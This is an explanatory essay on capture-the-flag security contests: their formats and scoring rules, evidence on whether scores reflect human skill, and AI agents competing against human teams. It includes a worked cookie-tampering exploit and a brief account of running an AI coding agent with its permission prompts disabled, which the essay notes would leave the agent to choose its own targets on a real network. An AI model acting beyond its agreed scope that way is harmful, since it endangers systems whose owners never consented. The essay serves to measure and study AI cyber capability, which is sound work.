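# Capture-the-flag contests as a measure of human and machine security skill

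## How capture-the-flag contests are designed and scored

A capture-the-flag contest (CTF) is a computer-security competition in which teams break into programs, websites and files that the organisers have deliberately made vulnerable. Each challenge hides a flag, a secret string of text that a team can read only after solving the challenge and then submits as proof. Students use the contests to learn, and companies use them to recruit. Because every contest ranks its teams, people have long treated the results as a rough measure of hacking skill. AI agents now enter the same contests, so their rankings can be compared with those of human teams. How useful that comparison is depends on what the points measure, and scoring rules differ a good deal between contests.

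### One challenge from start to finish

"Sticker Shop" is an invented example of the easiest kind of challenge. Its entry on the contest website has a category (web), a link, and a short description: the shop sells stickers and one flag, every visitor starts with 20 credits, and the flag costs 5,000.

The player opens the shop, tries to buy the flag and gets an error for insufficient credit. The player then opens the browser's developer tools and looks at the cookie, a small piece of text that a website stores in the visitor's browser and receives back with every request. This one reads `eyJjcmVkaXQiOjIwfQ==`. The two equals signs at the end suggest base64, a standard way of writing data in letters and digits, which anyone can decode. The cookie decodes to `{"credit":20}`, so the shop keeps each customer's balance on the customer's computer.

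The player changes the credit value from 20 to 9999, re-encodes the text as `eyJjcmVkaXQiOjk5OTl9`, pastes it over the old cookie and reloads the page. The shop's server cannot detect the edit. The player buys the flag, the page displays `flag{sign_your_cookies}`, and the player submits that string on the contest website. The contest software compares it with the stored answer and awards the team points.

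Real contests contain similar bugs. The player gjinikr (2026) described one from CyberChallenge.IT, an Italian university contest, in which a merchandise shop stored the shopping cart in an unsigned cookie. An attacker could write another customer's product number into the cart and view that customer's custom sticker, which had the flag printed on it. The fix for both shops is to have the server sign the cookie with a secret key and reject any cookie whose signature does not match.

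The scoreboard receives only the flag string, which is the same whether a team understood the flaw, guessed, had seventy members or pasted the challenge description into a chatbot.

### Categories

Organisers sort challenges by the skill they call on. The names vary a little, and the list in GZCTF's *challenge management*, the manual of one contest platform, runs to eleven, including hardware, mobile and blockchain. Most contests draw on these six:

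- Web: a live website with a flaw, as in the sticker shop.
- Cryptography ("crypto"): encrypted data, and often the program that encrypted it. The cipher itself is usually sound and the mistake lies in its use, for instance a "random" number that an attacker can predict.
- Reverse engineering ("rev"): a compiled program without its source code. The player works out what it does, and from that what input it accepts or what it conceals.
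- Binary exploitation ("pwn"): a compiled program running on the organisers' server. The player finds a memory error and uses it to take control of the program and read the flag from the server's disk.
- Forensics: a disk image, a recording of network traffic or a damaged file, from which the player recovers something.
- Open-source research (OSINT): a photograph, a username or some other scrap, which the player follows through public records to a name or place.

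Challenges that fit no other category are labeled "misc", and they include some of the oddest. One at the 2026 qualifier for the DEF CON contest consisted of photographs of paper strips, supposedly carried by pigeons, with network packets printed on them as rows of hexadecimal digits. CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026), an account by members of a joint Brazilian team, describes people typing in the digits by hand through the night. The strip they needed most, which held an administrator's eight-character login token, was missing, but a teammate noticed that the packet's checksum, a number computed from all of its contents, had survived. In the team's later reconstruction, the checksum reduced the possible tokens from about 4.3 billion to 34,800, few enough to try one by one.

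The sticker shop and pigeon packets challenges can each count as one solve, so much of the design of scoring rules aims to account for differences in difficulty.

### Formats

The first contest took place in 1996 at the fourth DEF CON, a hacker convention, according to CTF Wiki, a community handbook. It gave hackers an alternative to attacking real systems. For about five years the contest had no clear rules or common platform. Volunteer enthusiasts ran it, and each team brought its own machine to defend while attacking everyone else's. The Order of the Overflow credits the event with introducing the qualifying round, the Jeopardy-style board and scoring in which challenge values vary. That group later ran the DEF CON contest, so it has some stake in the event's legacy.

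In the Jeopardy format, named after the American quiz show, teams earn points by solving separate challenges from a shared list, without interacting with each other. The format is cheap to run online and can handle many teams. *BSidesSF CTF 2026* (2026), CTFtime's record of a 48-hour contest attached to a San Francisco security conference, lists 688 teams. The organisers set no limit on team size, saying they could not enforce one.

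In the attack-defence format, teams steal flags from each other's services while patching their own. Every team runs a copy of the same vulnerable software, so a flaw that a team finds in its own copy is also in everybody else's. At the start of each round, or "tick", the organisers plant a new flag in every copy. At CyberChallenge.IT 2026, roughly 84 teams ran four services in rounds of 120 seconds, and a stolen flag stayed valid for five rounds.

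King of the hill is the third common format. Debono (2026), in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, describes it as a challenge that the organisers evaluate repeatedly during the game. Teams submit a bot, a patch or a strategy. The organisers run the submissions against each other or in a shared environment and award points each round according to the current ranking. The challenge need not have a flag.

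Contests often combine formats. The DEF CON finals have combined attack-defence with king of the hill, and the 2026 qualifier put king of the hill challenges beside a Jeopardy board. Other contests have changed format. According to *The 2026 iCTF Competition* (2026) by Shellphish, a hacking team with roots at the University of California, Santa Barbara, the team's long-running iCTF was historically an attack-defence game, but the new version, which began in 2023, is Jeopardy-style. The choice of format matters when comparing humans with machines, because an attack-defence result depends on who else competes, while a Jeopardy challenge stays the same however good the other entrants are.

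### Scoring a Jeopardy contest

The simplest scoring rule fixes each challenge's points in advance, say 100 for an easy one and 500 for a hard one. This rewards players for solving many challenges, but organisers often set the points badly because they already know the solutions and so are poor judges of how hard they are to find.

Dynamic scoring lets the players set the price. It lowers a challenge's value for everyone as more teams solve it, and CTFd, the maker of a widely used contest platform, introduced it as a remedy for designers who misjudge difficulty. The organiser chooses an initial value, a minimum, and a "decay", which is the number of solves at which the value reaches the minimum. The formula in CTFd's *Dynamic Value* is

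value = ((minimum − initial) ÷ decay²) × solves² + initial

with the result rounded up to a whole number and never allowed below the minimum. Suppose the initial value is 500, the minimum 50 and the decay 100, the same figures as in the sample set-up in Pulumi's *ChallengeDynamic* (2026), a guide to configuring the platform. The first factor is then −450 ÷ 10,000, or −0.045. After one solve the value is 499.955, which rounds up to 500. After ten solves it is 496, after fifty 388, and after a hundred 50.

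CTFd's scoring curve, which lowers a challenge's value as more teams solve it, is a parabola that starts flat and ends steep. CTFd chose this shape so that hard challenges keep most of their value through the first few solves. A challenge that ten teams solve is worth almost as much as one that a single team solves.

In a hypothetical contest with 101 teams and eleven challenges, a hundred teams solve the same ten easy challenges and nothing else. The last team skips those ten, spends the whole weekend on the eleventh and is the only one to solve it. Each easy challenge has a hundred solves and is worth 50 points, so each of the hundred teams scores 10 × 50 = 500 points. The eleventh challenge has one solve and is worth 500 points, so all 101 teams tie.

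Whether that is fair depends on what one wants the score to mean, but the arithmetic is fragile either way. Had the lone team also found time for a single easy flag, it would have finished on 550 and won outright. Under other published rules the two achievements would not have come out equal in the first place:

- SHEcurity CTF (2026), a student-oriented contest, starts each challenge at 500 points and takes off 10 for every further solve, down to a floor of 100.
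- GZCTF uses exponential decay, which falls fastest at the beginning. The organiser sets the floor, as a share of the starting value, and a coefficient for the speed of the fall.
- rCTF's *Scoring providers*, the documentation of another platform, includes a rule under which a challenge pays its full value for up to two solves and nothing after that.

The table shows each rule applied to a challenge that starts at 500 points, with a floor of 10% and a coefficient of 10 for the exponential rule.

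| Rule | 1 solve | 10 solves | 50 solves | 100 solves | Ten challenges with 100 solves each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parabola (floor 50, decay 100) | 500 | 496 | 388 | 50 | 500 |
| Straight line (−10 per solve, floor 100) | 500 | 410 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Exponential | 500 | 232 | 53 | 50 | 500 |
| Nothing after two solves | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the straight line the lone team loses by 500 points, and under the last rule it is the only team with any points. The players did the same things in every row. (Some organisers have since moved to steeper curves so that one rare solve can decide a contest.)

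Under dynamic scoring, a team's total can fall as other teams solve the same challenges. In the example, a team that solved all ten easy challenges in the first hour, when only five teams had done so, would have had 4,990 points then and 500 by the end. Dynamic scoring also does not in itself reward speed, because the first team to solve a challenge ends up with the same points for it as the hundredth.

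Speed can affect scores in other ways. Contests can give a bonus to the first team to solve a challenge, as SHEcurity CTF does; players call the first solve "first blood". They can also base a challenge's point value on its first-solve time, the time from its release until the first team solves it. rCTF offers a rule of this kind, which gives few points for a challenge solved early and the maximum for one that stays unsolved for the first 80% of the event. This rule uses the fastest team's time to measure difficulty for everyone, and if AI agents are competing, that team may well be an agent.

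Solve time most often affects rankings through the tie-break. When two teams have the same score, CTFd ranks the team that reached it first above the other. rCTF's *Leaderboard* describes a similar rule, in which the team with the earlier last solve wins and organisers can mark certain challenges whose solve times are compared first. In the example of the 101 teams, the only team to solve the hard eleventh challenge would place 101st if it did so on Sunday and the others had finished their easy challenges by Saturday.

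Tie-breaks mattered little for most of the format's history because the top teams seldom had equal scores. They matter more when several entrants solve every challenge, because the order among those entrants then depends only on time.

### Scoring by rounds

Attack-defence scoring has to assign values to attacking, defending and keeping the service running. Order of the Overflow's *A New Order for a New Era* sets out the rules that the 2018 DEF CON finals used to combine the three.

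A team earned one attack point for each flag it stole, and one defence point for each of its own services that survived a round in which somebody exploited another team's copy of it. In king of the hill, the top five solutions in each round earned 10, 6, 3, 2 and 1 points. The organisers then divided each of a team's three totals by the highest total in that category, and weighted the results 40% for attack, 40% for defence and 20% for king of the hill.

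The following year's final score, out of 1,000, came from the same recipe:

score = 400 × (a ÷ best a) + 400 × (d ÷ best d) + 200 × (k ÷ best k)

where a, d and k are a team's attack, defence and king of the hill points. A team with half as many stolen flags as the best attacker, 80% of the best defender's points and the top king of the hill total would score 200 + 320 + 200 = 720. In the Order of the Overflow's *final scores* for 2019, the team saarsec stole 292 flags and finished on 235 points. KaisHack GoN stole two flags in the entire game and finished on 281, having done better in defence (88 points to 58) and in king of the hill. Anyone who took the final ranking for a list of the best attackers would have those two teams the wrong way round.

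Most attack-defence contests penalise a team when its service stops working, because the surest way to protect a service is to switch it off. CBS CTF multiplies the points a team earns on a service by the percentage of time the service was running properly, so a team whose service worked half the time keeps half its points. The 2018 DEF CON rules had no uptime score. Instead, the organisers took over running the servers, tested every patch themselves and refused to install any that broke the service.

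Speed matters much more here than on a Jeopardy board, because a working attack scores again in every round until the victims patch. At CyberChallenge.IT, rounds lasted two minutes and gjinikr's team had about 80 opponents, so an exploit that took one flag from each of them every round could bring in up to 2,400 flags an hour. Finding the flaw an hour earlier could add that many flags if the team automated the attack. Its script attacked the other teams in parallel and usually got through all of them in 45 to 70 seconds, but in the first round the scoreboard accepted only 234 of the 650 flags the script submitted.

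An attack-defence score mixes skill at finding flaws with skill at running a small, fast operation under pressure. The designers of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest in which only machines played, built their scoring around such effects. According to *House Rules* (IEEE Security & Privacy, 2018), they wanted rules that encouraged automated reasoning about software, discouraged collusion, and imposed constraints like those of real systems, so that the winning programs would be useful outside the game.

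### How CTFtime rates events and teams

Scores from different contests do not share a scale. CTFtime, a volunteer-run website that keeps the calendar and the results of most public contests, converts them into one yearly rating per team. Its page CTFtime's *Rating is counted per-year* lists the ingredients, and the published results fit this rule:

rating points = event weight × (team's points ÷ winner's points + 1 ÷ team's place)

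The winner of an event thus receives twice its weight in rating points. FAUST CTF 2025, an attack-defence contest, had a weight of 92.5, and its winner received 185.0 rating points (CTFtime, 2025). The second team scored 43,718 points to the winner's 45,006, so the rule gives it 92.5 × (0.971 + 0.5) = 136.1 rating points, which matches CTFtime's table. The runner-up scored 3% fewer points than the winner in the contest but received 26% fewer rating points.

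The rating formula's term for place gives different ratings to teams that tie on points. At BSidesSF CTF 2026, the top sixteen teams all finished with 6,244 points, yet first place earned 50 rating points, second earned 37.5 and sixteenth earned 26.6.

Only a team's ten best results in a year count toward its rating, which limits the advantage of playing every weekend. The rating therefore reflects a team's best performances rather than its typical ones.

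The event weight, which can be at most 100, comes mostly from a vote. According to CTFtime's *WTF is CTF?*, members of the previous year's top 50 teams and of teams that scored in the event may vote, provided their team has played at least two events and they joined it beforehand. Organisers and the winning team may not vote. A new event can receive at most 25, and its weight can then grow by a factor of at most 1.5 a year, or 2 for attack-defence. A Jeopardy contest therefore needs at least five editions to reach 100, and an attack-defence contest at least three.

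Voters are not asked to judge difficulty alone, and they also consider how well an event ran and how much they enjoyed it. On the CTFtime (2025) voting page for one attack-defence event, whose weight stood at 91.77, players gave 100 because they had enjoyed themselves and took off points for network trouble. The weight is best read as a measure of an event's reputation among regular players, which presumably goes with difficulty but is not the same. A team's rating therefore reflects the reputations of the events it entered, as well as the effects of each event's scoring rule on its points.

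### Who enters

The same scoreboard can now include three kinds of entrant, so entrants need to be defined in a way they didn't until recently. Any comparison of humans and machines depends on the differences between these kinds.

A human-only team uses no AI model to solve challenges, either because the rules forbid it or because the team has declared that it won't. LakeCTF, hosted by the Swiss university EPFL, bans all participants from using generative AI, except for machine translation. Its *The no-LLM policy* acknowledges that the organisers rely on trust, as they always have for the ban on sharing flags. UMassCTF (2026) offered an "Old Fashioned" division with the same challenges as its regular one.

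An AI-assisted team consists of people who use chatbots or direct agents while competing. Their use of AI can range from asking one question about an unfamiliar file format to supervising a dozen agents. Some organisers welcome all of it. OWASP's *The Fine Print*, the rules of a contest in finding and patching flaws, calls AI tools "part of the intended workflow". The Brazilian team at the DEF CON qualifier declared its work "HumanLedAi", one of the labels the event provided. People transcribed the pigeon packets, and a person thought of using the checksum. The checksum only helped if every other byte of the packet was right, including a timestamp that was also missing and that two players had each guessed wrong. A third player asked an agent to infer the timestamp from neighbouring packets, and the agent got it right. The team, with about 73 participants, finished 28th of 686, but the scoreboard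 could not show how much of that result was due to the people and how much to the software.

An autonomous agent is an AI model with tools that works on challenges without human direction, though people still choose the model, start the run and pay for it. At the DEF CON convention in 2026, a community group called the AI Village ran a contest only for autonomous agents. AI Village's *HalCTF* describes agents that work out their own attacks once a run begins and send their requests for reasoning to a model service that the organisers provide.

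In such a contest, the builders mainly contribute the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. A language model on its own only produces text. To solve the sticker shop, the harness first sends the model the challenge description and a list of available tools. The model replies with a command that fetches the page, and the harness runs it and returns the output, including the cookie. The model then outputs commands to decode the cookie and send a request with an altered version. The loop continues until a string in the flag format appears and the harness submits it, or until the run reaches its token budget, the cap on how much text the model may read and write. If the harness cannot display an image, the model will fail the pigeon challenge even if it reasons well about checksums. The model's name is therefore only part of the description of an autonomous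 agent.

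## How far a score reflects human security skill

Before AI could solve challenges, a flag on the scoreboard meant at least that some person had found it. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe the accompanying assumption that a result reflected knowledge, persistence and the ability to use tools well under time pressure. They study picoCTF, an online contest run by Carnegie Mellon University that is open to anyone and offers prizes to American school pupils. Its records from 2021 to 2024 fit the assumption reasonably well. Hard challenges stopped most competitors, and the top teams stayed clearly ahead of the middle.

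A stable ranking shows that a contest measures something consistently. To find out whether it measures security skill, researchers have to compare scores with other evidence, such as exam marks or performance at work. They have made a few comparisons with exam marks and almost none with performance at work.

### What the challenges cover

After a contest, players often publish write-ups, step-by-step accounts of how they solved a challenge. In *Cybersecurity Knowledge and Skills Taught in Capture the Flag Challenges*, Švábenský and colleagues (2021) collected 15,963 write-ups dating back to 2012 and searched them for keywords from a standard university cybersecurity curriculum. Cryptography and network security came up often, while human topics, such as social engineering (tricking people rather than machines), rarely did.

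The method is crude, because a keyword shows only that a write-up mentions a topic, and players choose which solutions to publish. But the pattern matches the categories on a typical Jeopardy board, most of which involve attacking or taking apart software. A high score can therefore be evidence only of technical skill, and mostly of attacking skill. US Cyber Games, which runs contests itself, concedes that the overlap between contests and daily work is harder to see for the 95% of security professionals who are not penetration testers.

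### Flags compared with course marks

The best evidence comes from universities that have used challenges as coursework. *An Offline Capture The Flag-Style Virtual Machine* (Chothia and Novakovic, 2015) reports on three runs of introductory security courses at the University of Birmingham. Students had to find flags and write up how they got them, usually explaining the flaw and suggesting a fix. The markers graded the written work and used the flags only to check it, so the flags and the written work can be compared.

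The table gives the correlation between flags found and written marks. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship.

| Course run | All students | Written mark 70 or above | Written mark below 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2014 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| Autumn 2014 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Spring 2015 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

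Flags correlated very strongly with marks across the whole class, but much less among the best students. Part of that drop occurs because marks between 70 and 100 have less room to vary than marks between 0 and 70, and a narrow range lowers a correlation. But Chothia and Novakovic also read the students' answers. Everyone who had found a flag understood the basics, but in the reverse-engineering exercise weaker students had found it by trial and error, while stronger ones could explain how the whole program worked. Some of the best answers came from students who had missed some of the flags. The correlation among the best students was highest in the 2015 run, which had dropped the reverse-engineering exercise and no longer required fixes.

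These figures probably overstate how well contest scores reflect skill, because the written marks were for the same challenges as the flags. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses* (Vykopal, Švábenský and Chang, 2020) reports a stricter comparison from a university in Singapore, where 37 students played two Jeopardy contests as individual homework. Their contest scores correlated at 0.49 with the final exam and 0.50 with all their other assessments together, so a student's rank in the contests accounted for about a quarter (0.5 squared) of the variation in rank elsewhere. The midterm and final exam correlated at 0.89.

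Several features of the homework made its scores a less precise measure of skill. Students had more than three weeks for each contest and could open hints without losing points, and at least half of them got full marks on the standard challenges. Without the optional bonus challenges, the correlation between homework and exam scores was only 0.31. Some students also seem to have shared flags. Eight times, a student submitted a correct flag to the wrong challenge, and in two of those cases the student had not yet unlocked the challenge it belonged to.

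Smaller studies add little evidence. *Effectiveness of CTF education* (Meinsma, Barjas and colleagues, 2022) followed 17 consenting players at one Dutch contest and 19 at a rerun. Self-described beginners did as well as some "average" players, and some "average" players beat more experienced ones. With so few players and challenges meant to be easy, these results could be due to a fault in the self-ratings or in the contest.

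### Hiring and performance at work

Employers act as though contest results reflect skill. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues, 2021) names the US National Security Agency, Google and Facebook among the bodies that organise contests to find recruits. The American broadcaster Marketplace (2016) reported that John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills, follows the results of a contest called NetWars to look for people to hire. NIST (2022), the US standards agency, lists an opportunity to identify talent among the things that competitions "have proven to" offer. That claim is weaker than it looks, because a contest can offer the opportunity and still rank people badly.

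Most surveys in this literature study who is drawn to security work. In *Profiling cybersecurity competition participants* (2017), Bashir, Wee and colleagues surveyed 588 people who had entered CSAW, New York University's annual contest, about their personalities, interests and ways of making decisions. In a follow-up, *Self-efficacy in Cybersecurity Tasks*, Wee, Bashir and Memon asked 195 CSAW entrants how confident they were at 20 security tasks, such as removing malware or reverse engineering. Self-reported confidence correlated with self-reported contest score at 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation.

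The same survey provides the evidence closest to the workplace. Among the 88 respondents with security jobs, the confident ones were more satisfied (0.32) and felt that they fitted their organisation better (0.37), but these figures don't show whether high scorers were better at the job.

A proper test of how well contest scores reflect security skill would place people with a wide range of scores in similar jobs and have supervisors who don't know the scores rate their work. An employer who hires only high scorers can't run this test, because there are no low scorers to compare them with.

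### What else goes into a score

A contest score belongs to a team, and it can depend on the team's size as well as its members' skill. Entrants surveyed by Wee and colleagues had competed alone and in teams of up to 43, with an average of five. In a Jeopardy-style contest the challenges are separate, so a larger team can work on more of them at once.

Specialisation widens the gap between a team's score and what its members could score alone. For example, a board might have five categories of ten challenges, and a team might have five players who each specialise in a different category, solving nine challenges there and one in each of the others. Each player alone would solve 13 of the 50 challenges (26%), but the team would solve at least 45 (90%).

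Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 17 of the 25 members of the top five teams at picoCTF 2019, and every team had divided the work by specialty. One player's ideal team of five had two people for reverse engineering and binary exploitation, two for web and forensics, and one for everything else. The members of the second- and third-placed teams had not worked together before, so their results reflected good recruiting as well as individual ability.

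Teamwork matters in defence too. *Cyber Teaming and Role Specialization in a Cyber Security Defense Competition* (2018) reports that experience, collaboration and specialised roles all predicted a better score in a contest where eight teams of eight students protected a fictional company's network. With only eight teams, it is hard to separate the effects of these three factors, which probably go together.

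Practice with the format also raises scores. A player who has seen an unsigned cookie in one challenge will check for it within seconds in the next, and years of write-ups describe the common tricks. Some of this is expertise, since professionals also work by recognising familiar flaws, but some is only knowledge of how challenge authors think. Vykopal and colleagues note the complaint that some challenges are deliberately ambiguous or padded with artificial obstacles. A regular player presumably copes with those better than an equally skilled newcomer.

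So does free time. picoCTF 2019 was open for two weeks, and a student with nothing else on could put in far more hours than somebody with a job. In the Singapore course, among students with below-average marks, the score on the second contest correlated at 0.61 with the time they spent in it. (This could run either way, as students who are solving challenges have more reason to stay.)

A team's rank depends on who else signed up. At picoCTF 2019, 46,052 teams registered, 18,201 solved at least one challenge and 13 solved all 124. A team that solved one introductory challenge therefore beat 60% of the registered teams. In 2026, 4,338 of the 14,286 participants were in middle or high school. A claim to have "beat 90% of human teams" is hard to interpret without knowing how many of those teams were serious and how many were schoolchildren.

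### A contest and a penetration test

In a penetration test, a client pays professionals to attack its systems within agreed limits and report the weaknesses. This is probably the security job most like a contest, so if contest skill carries over anywhere, it should carry over here. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) sets out five differences between penetration tests and contests. The firm sells security assessments, so it benefits if they are hard to automate, but the differences are fairly uncontroversial. They are easiest to see if we suppose the sticker shop was a real business whose owner had hired a tester.

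1. Goal. The contest player knows that there is one flag and that the author has left a way to reach it. The tester is looking for every weakness that matters, without knowing how many there are or when to stop.
2. Proof. The contest website accepts the flag and the player is certainly right. A tester who finds a page of order data open to the public has to learn whether the owner meant it to be public. Include Security gives this kind of mistake as a common false alarm.
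3. Size. A challenge might be one program, a website with fewer than ten addresses or 200 lines of encryption code. A client's system can run to millions of lines, including parts that the tester can't see or run.
4. Reporting. The flag is all that the player has to deliver. The tester has to explain each finding, judge its severity and persuade the client that it matters. A tester who gets halfway through an attack still has something to report, while a player who gets halfway scores nothing.
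5. Scope. Breaking the rules of a contest leads to disqualification at worst. A tester who wanders from the shop's server into its payment provider's could do serious damage to a company that never agreed to the test.

For people, most of these gaps are skills that the contest doesn't test. A good player who joins a testing firm already knows not to knock a live shop offline, and can learn from colleagues how to stay within scope and write for a client. The Birmingham marks suggest that explaining a flaw is a partly separate ability, so a contest win is weaker evidence of skill at reporting flaws than of skill at finding them.

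Some of the same gaps directly help an AI agent in the contest. The biggest advantage is probably instant proof. An agent can try fifty ideas, and if one produces the flag, the other forty-nine have wasted only time and tokens. In a penetration test, nothing automatically separates the right idea from the wrong ones, and if the agent reports all fifty, somebody has to check them. People also have wrong ideas, but they work more slowly and try fewer, so they gain less from having each idea checked instantly and reliably.

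A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. Most challenges fit within that limit, but millions of lines of code do not. A human tester also struggles with that much code, but can learn about a client's business over weeks and ask the client questions. Old write-ups help both kinds of entrant, but nobody reads all 15,963, whereas a model may have been trained on many of them.

The same behaviour differs most in its consequences between a contest and client work when it affects scope, the set of systems a tester is allowed to attack. The player from Include Security at BSidesSF 2026 ran an AI coding agent with its permission prompts switched off, so that it could execute any command without asking. That was reasonable on a virtual machine set up for the contest, but on a client's network it would leave the agent to decide for itself which systems it was allowed to attack.

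If an agent and a person earned the same contest score, it would therefore overstate the agent's readiness for professional testing more than the person's, at least for the models Include Security was using in early 2026. It is less clear how long this will last. Include Security observes that many successes in AI bug-finding involved turning the job into something close to a contest challenge, with a narrow target and notes on earlier flaws. If a harness can do this for a whole client system, contests and professional tests will differ less in goal and size, though the client will still have to say what was meant to be public.

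### The case that contests do find experts

Defenders of contests can accept nearly all of these criticisms and still argue that nobody solves the hardest challenges without real expertise. One example is "zero_to_hero", a hard challenge at picoCTF 2019. It gave players a program with a memory bug and a recent version of the C standard library, which manages the program's memory. The library included a patch against a known attack in which a program releases the same block of memory twice. To get around the patch, players had to overflow a single byte to change the block's recorded size, release the block again, and use the double release to overwrite an address that the program calls whenever it frees memory. They also needed professional reverse-engineering tools. Players are very unlikely to find such a solution by trial and error.

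Solving a challenge in the leading contests can be nearly the same as professional security work. According to *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025), these contests often build challenges on current real systems, and a solution may require a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

*Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025) cites earlier research showing that people can apply techniques from contest exercises in real penetration tests. This supports contests as training but doesn't show that they rank people correctly. The Include Security player finished fifth at BSidesSF in 2025 while playing alone, which suggests that a professional's skills can make up for a lack of teammates. However, this is one case, and almost half the players in the room had ChatGPT open that year.

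A strong result in a hard contest is good evidence that someone on the team is skilled, but a weak result is poor evidence that nobody is. If a team solved "zero_to_hero" honestly, somebody on it could exploit that kind of bug. If the team didn't solve it, perhaps nobody could, or perhaps the one person who could was absent. Even after a strong result, an employer still has to work out which member had the skill. Players face the same problem when they recruit each other, and Cuevas and colleagues found that they relied on past results, word of mouth and write-ups.

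A score reflects human skill only if a person found the flag. Kearns and colleagues argue that by 2026 picoCTF could no longer reliably distinguish participants who understood a solution from those who could only obtain one. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that at a campus contest that allowed AI, eight of the ten highest scorers had attended two or fewer contests before, though a campus event may not have attracted many veterans.

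## Contests where AI agents entered alongside human teams

Since early 2025, researchers and companies have been entering AI agents in contests designed for people, mostly in the Jeopardy format. The agents' results range from no solves to first place. Differences between the models explain only part of that range. Much of the rest comes from which challenges the organisers picked, how long the agents ran and how much people helped them.

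### AI vs. Humans

In March 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, and Hack The Box, a company that sells security training and hosts contests, ran a 48-hour contest called AI vs. Humans. Palisade was interested in elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model is capable of. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) argue that a single organisation testing a model often underrates it. They cite a test suite on which the original researchers got GPT-4o to solve up to 40% of the challenges, while Palisade got it to solve 92% after working on the harness for five weeks. They hoped $7,500 in prizes would attract outside teams to do the same kind of work.

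The organisers made the contest easy for the agents. All 20 challenges were cryptography or reverse engineering, and teams could solve them without contacting a remote server. Palisade tested one of its older agents on similar challenges and aimed for a difficulty at which that agent would solve about half. In the contest, the agent solved 14 of the 20, and four of the seven agents in Palisade's results solved 19.

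The best agent, CAI, made by the Spanish company Alias Robotics, came 20th. According to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), 19 human teams solved all 20 challenges. CAI solved 19 and ranked first among the teams with that total, which were ordered by speed. Hack The Box guesses that the remaining challenge required reading a program's memory while it ran or undoing heavy scrambling of its code.

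Petrov and Volkov report that CAI, which placed 20th, was in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams and the top 13% of the 158 teams that solved at least one challenge. The other 245 teams presumably include some that signed up and never opened a challenge. If 400 more teams had done that, the same result would have put CAI in the top 2.5% of registered teams.

Excluding every team without a solve overcorrects, because some of them tried and failed. The best denominator is probably the number of teams that attempted a challenge. Hack The Box later published that number for another contest, NeuroGrid, in its *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*. Of the 1,337 human-only teams that registered, 958 attempted a challenge and 441 solved at least one.

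The choice of denominator made a similar difference at two other contests that month. Anthropic entered its model Claude in picoCTF (*Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions*, 2025), and Alias Robotics entered CAI in Cyber Apocalypse, Hack The Box's large annual contest.

| Contest (March 2025) | Agent | Place | Among registered teams | Among teams with a solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
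| picoCTF | Claude | 297 | top 2.8% of 10,460 | top 4.5% of 6,533 |
| AI vs. Humans | CAI | 20 | top 5.0% of 403 | top 12.7% of 158 |
| Cyber Apocalypse | CAI | 859 | top 10.6% of 8,129 | top 21.5% of 3,994 |

Published accounts of AI vs. Humans differ on how many AI teams took part. Hack The Box writes that five of eight AI teams solved 19 challenges, while Palisade reports four of seven. The counts are consistent if Palisade left out one team. Anthropic ranks its own entry 30th overall and fourth of eight AI teams, but the agent in 30th place on Palisade's list is third of seven. The missing team must have finished above Anthropic's entry, so it must also have solved 19.

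Hack The Box also wrongly says that the agents competed against 403 human teams. That figure counts all registered teams, including the AI ones. Kearns and colleagues repeat both of Hack The Box's figures, so a reader could easily believe that CAI beat 383 human teams that were all trying.

The AI entrants were self-selected. Palisade invited nine startups that sell AI hacking tools, and none took part. One of two invited AI labs accepted, as did one of three invited researchers, and Alias Robotics and a few individuals volunteered. Stronger commercial agents may therefore not have entered. The fastest human teams were also far from typical. When Palisade asked how they had kept pace with the agents, players said they had years of contest experience and knew the standard techniques.

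The agents that entered took very different amounts of work to build. Alias Robotics spent about 500 hours developing CAI's harness, while the builder of an entry called imperturbable spent 17 hours. Palisade entered Claude Code, a coding agent that anyone can buy, with a prompt for solving CTF challenges, and came 21st. All three solved 19 challenges, so the extra work at most made the agents faster in this contest.

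### The same agents on a broader board

Cyber Apocalypse opened five days after AI vs. Humans ended, with 62 challenges from a much wider range of categories. Palisade invited the same AI teams, and two of them entered a total of four agents. CAI solved 20 challenges. Palisade's Claude Code solved five and placed 2,496th, and Palisade's two other agents solved three and two.

Petrov and Volkov blame Palisade's poor results on the harness, which they hadn't designed to work with external machines, though about two-thirds of the challenges required that. In a challenge like the sticker shop, the flag exists only on the organisers' server. If the harness can't send requests to that server, the model can't get the flag, even if it knows exactly how to edit the cookie.

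The harness can't be the whole explanation, though. Excluding two-thirds of the 62 challenges leaves about 21 that Claude Code could have worked on, and it solved five of them after solving 19 of 20 the week before. The most likely reason is that Palisade had chosen the earlier challenges with agents in mind and nobody had done so for Cyber Apocalypse.

CAI finished 859th partly because its operators switched it off. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, an account by Alias Robotics of its own entries, say that they stopped CAI after three hours, when it was in 22nd place. Everyone else could play on for days. The 22nd place probably flatters CAI, because agents tend to solve what they can early and then slow down, and the 859th place is harsh on it for a three-hour run. (Petrov and Volkov also used the contest data to estimate the length of task,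 in human working time, that agents could manage, and arrived at about an hour.)

### Difficulty, length and human help

Between February and June 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in seven contests. Five consisted of separate challenges and two were in network defence. Anthropic sells Claude, but its account is more believable than most because it reported failures as well as successes. Claude solved 32 of 41 challenges at picoCTF, which is aimed at school pupils, and 19 of 20 at AI vs. Humans. It solved none at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, two of the hardest contests of the year. About 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved none, so Claude's ranking depended heavily on the contest.

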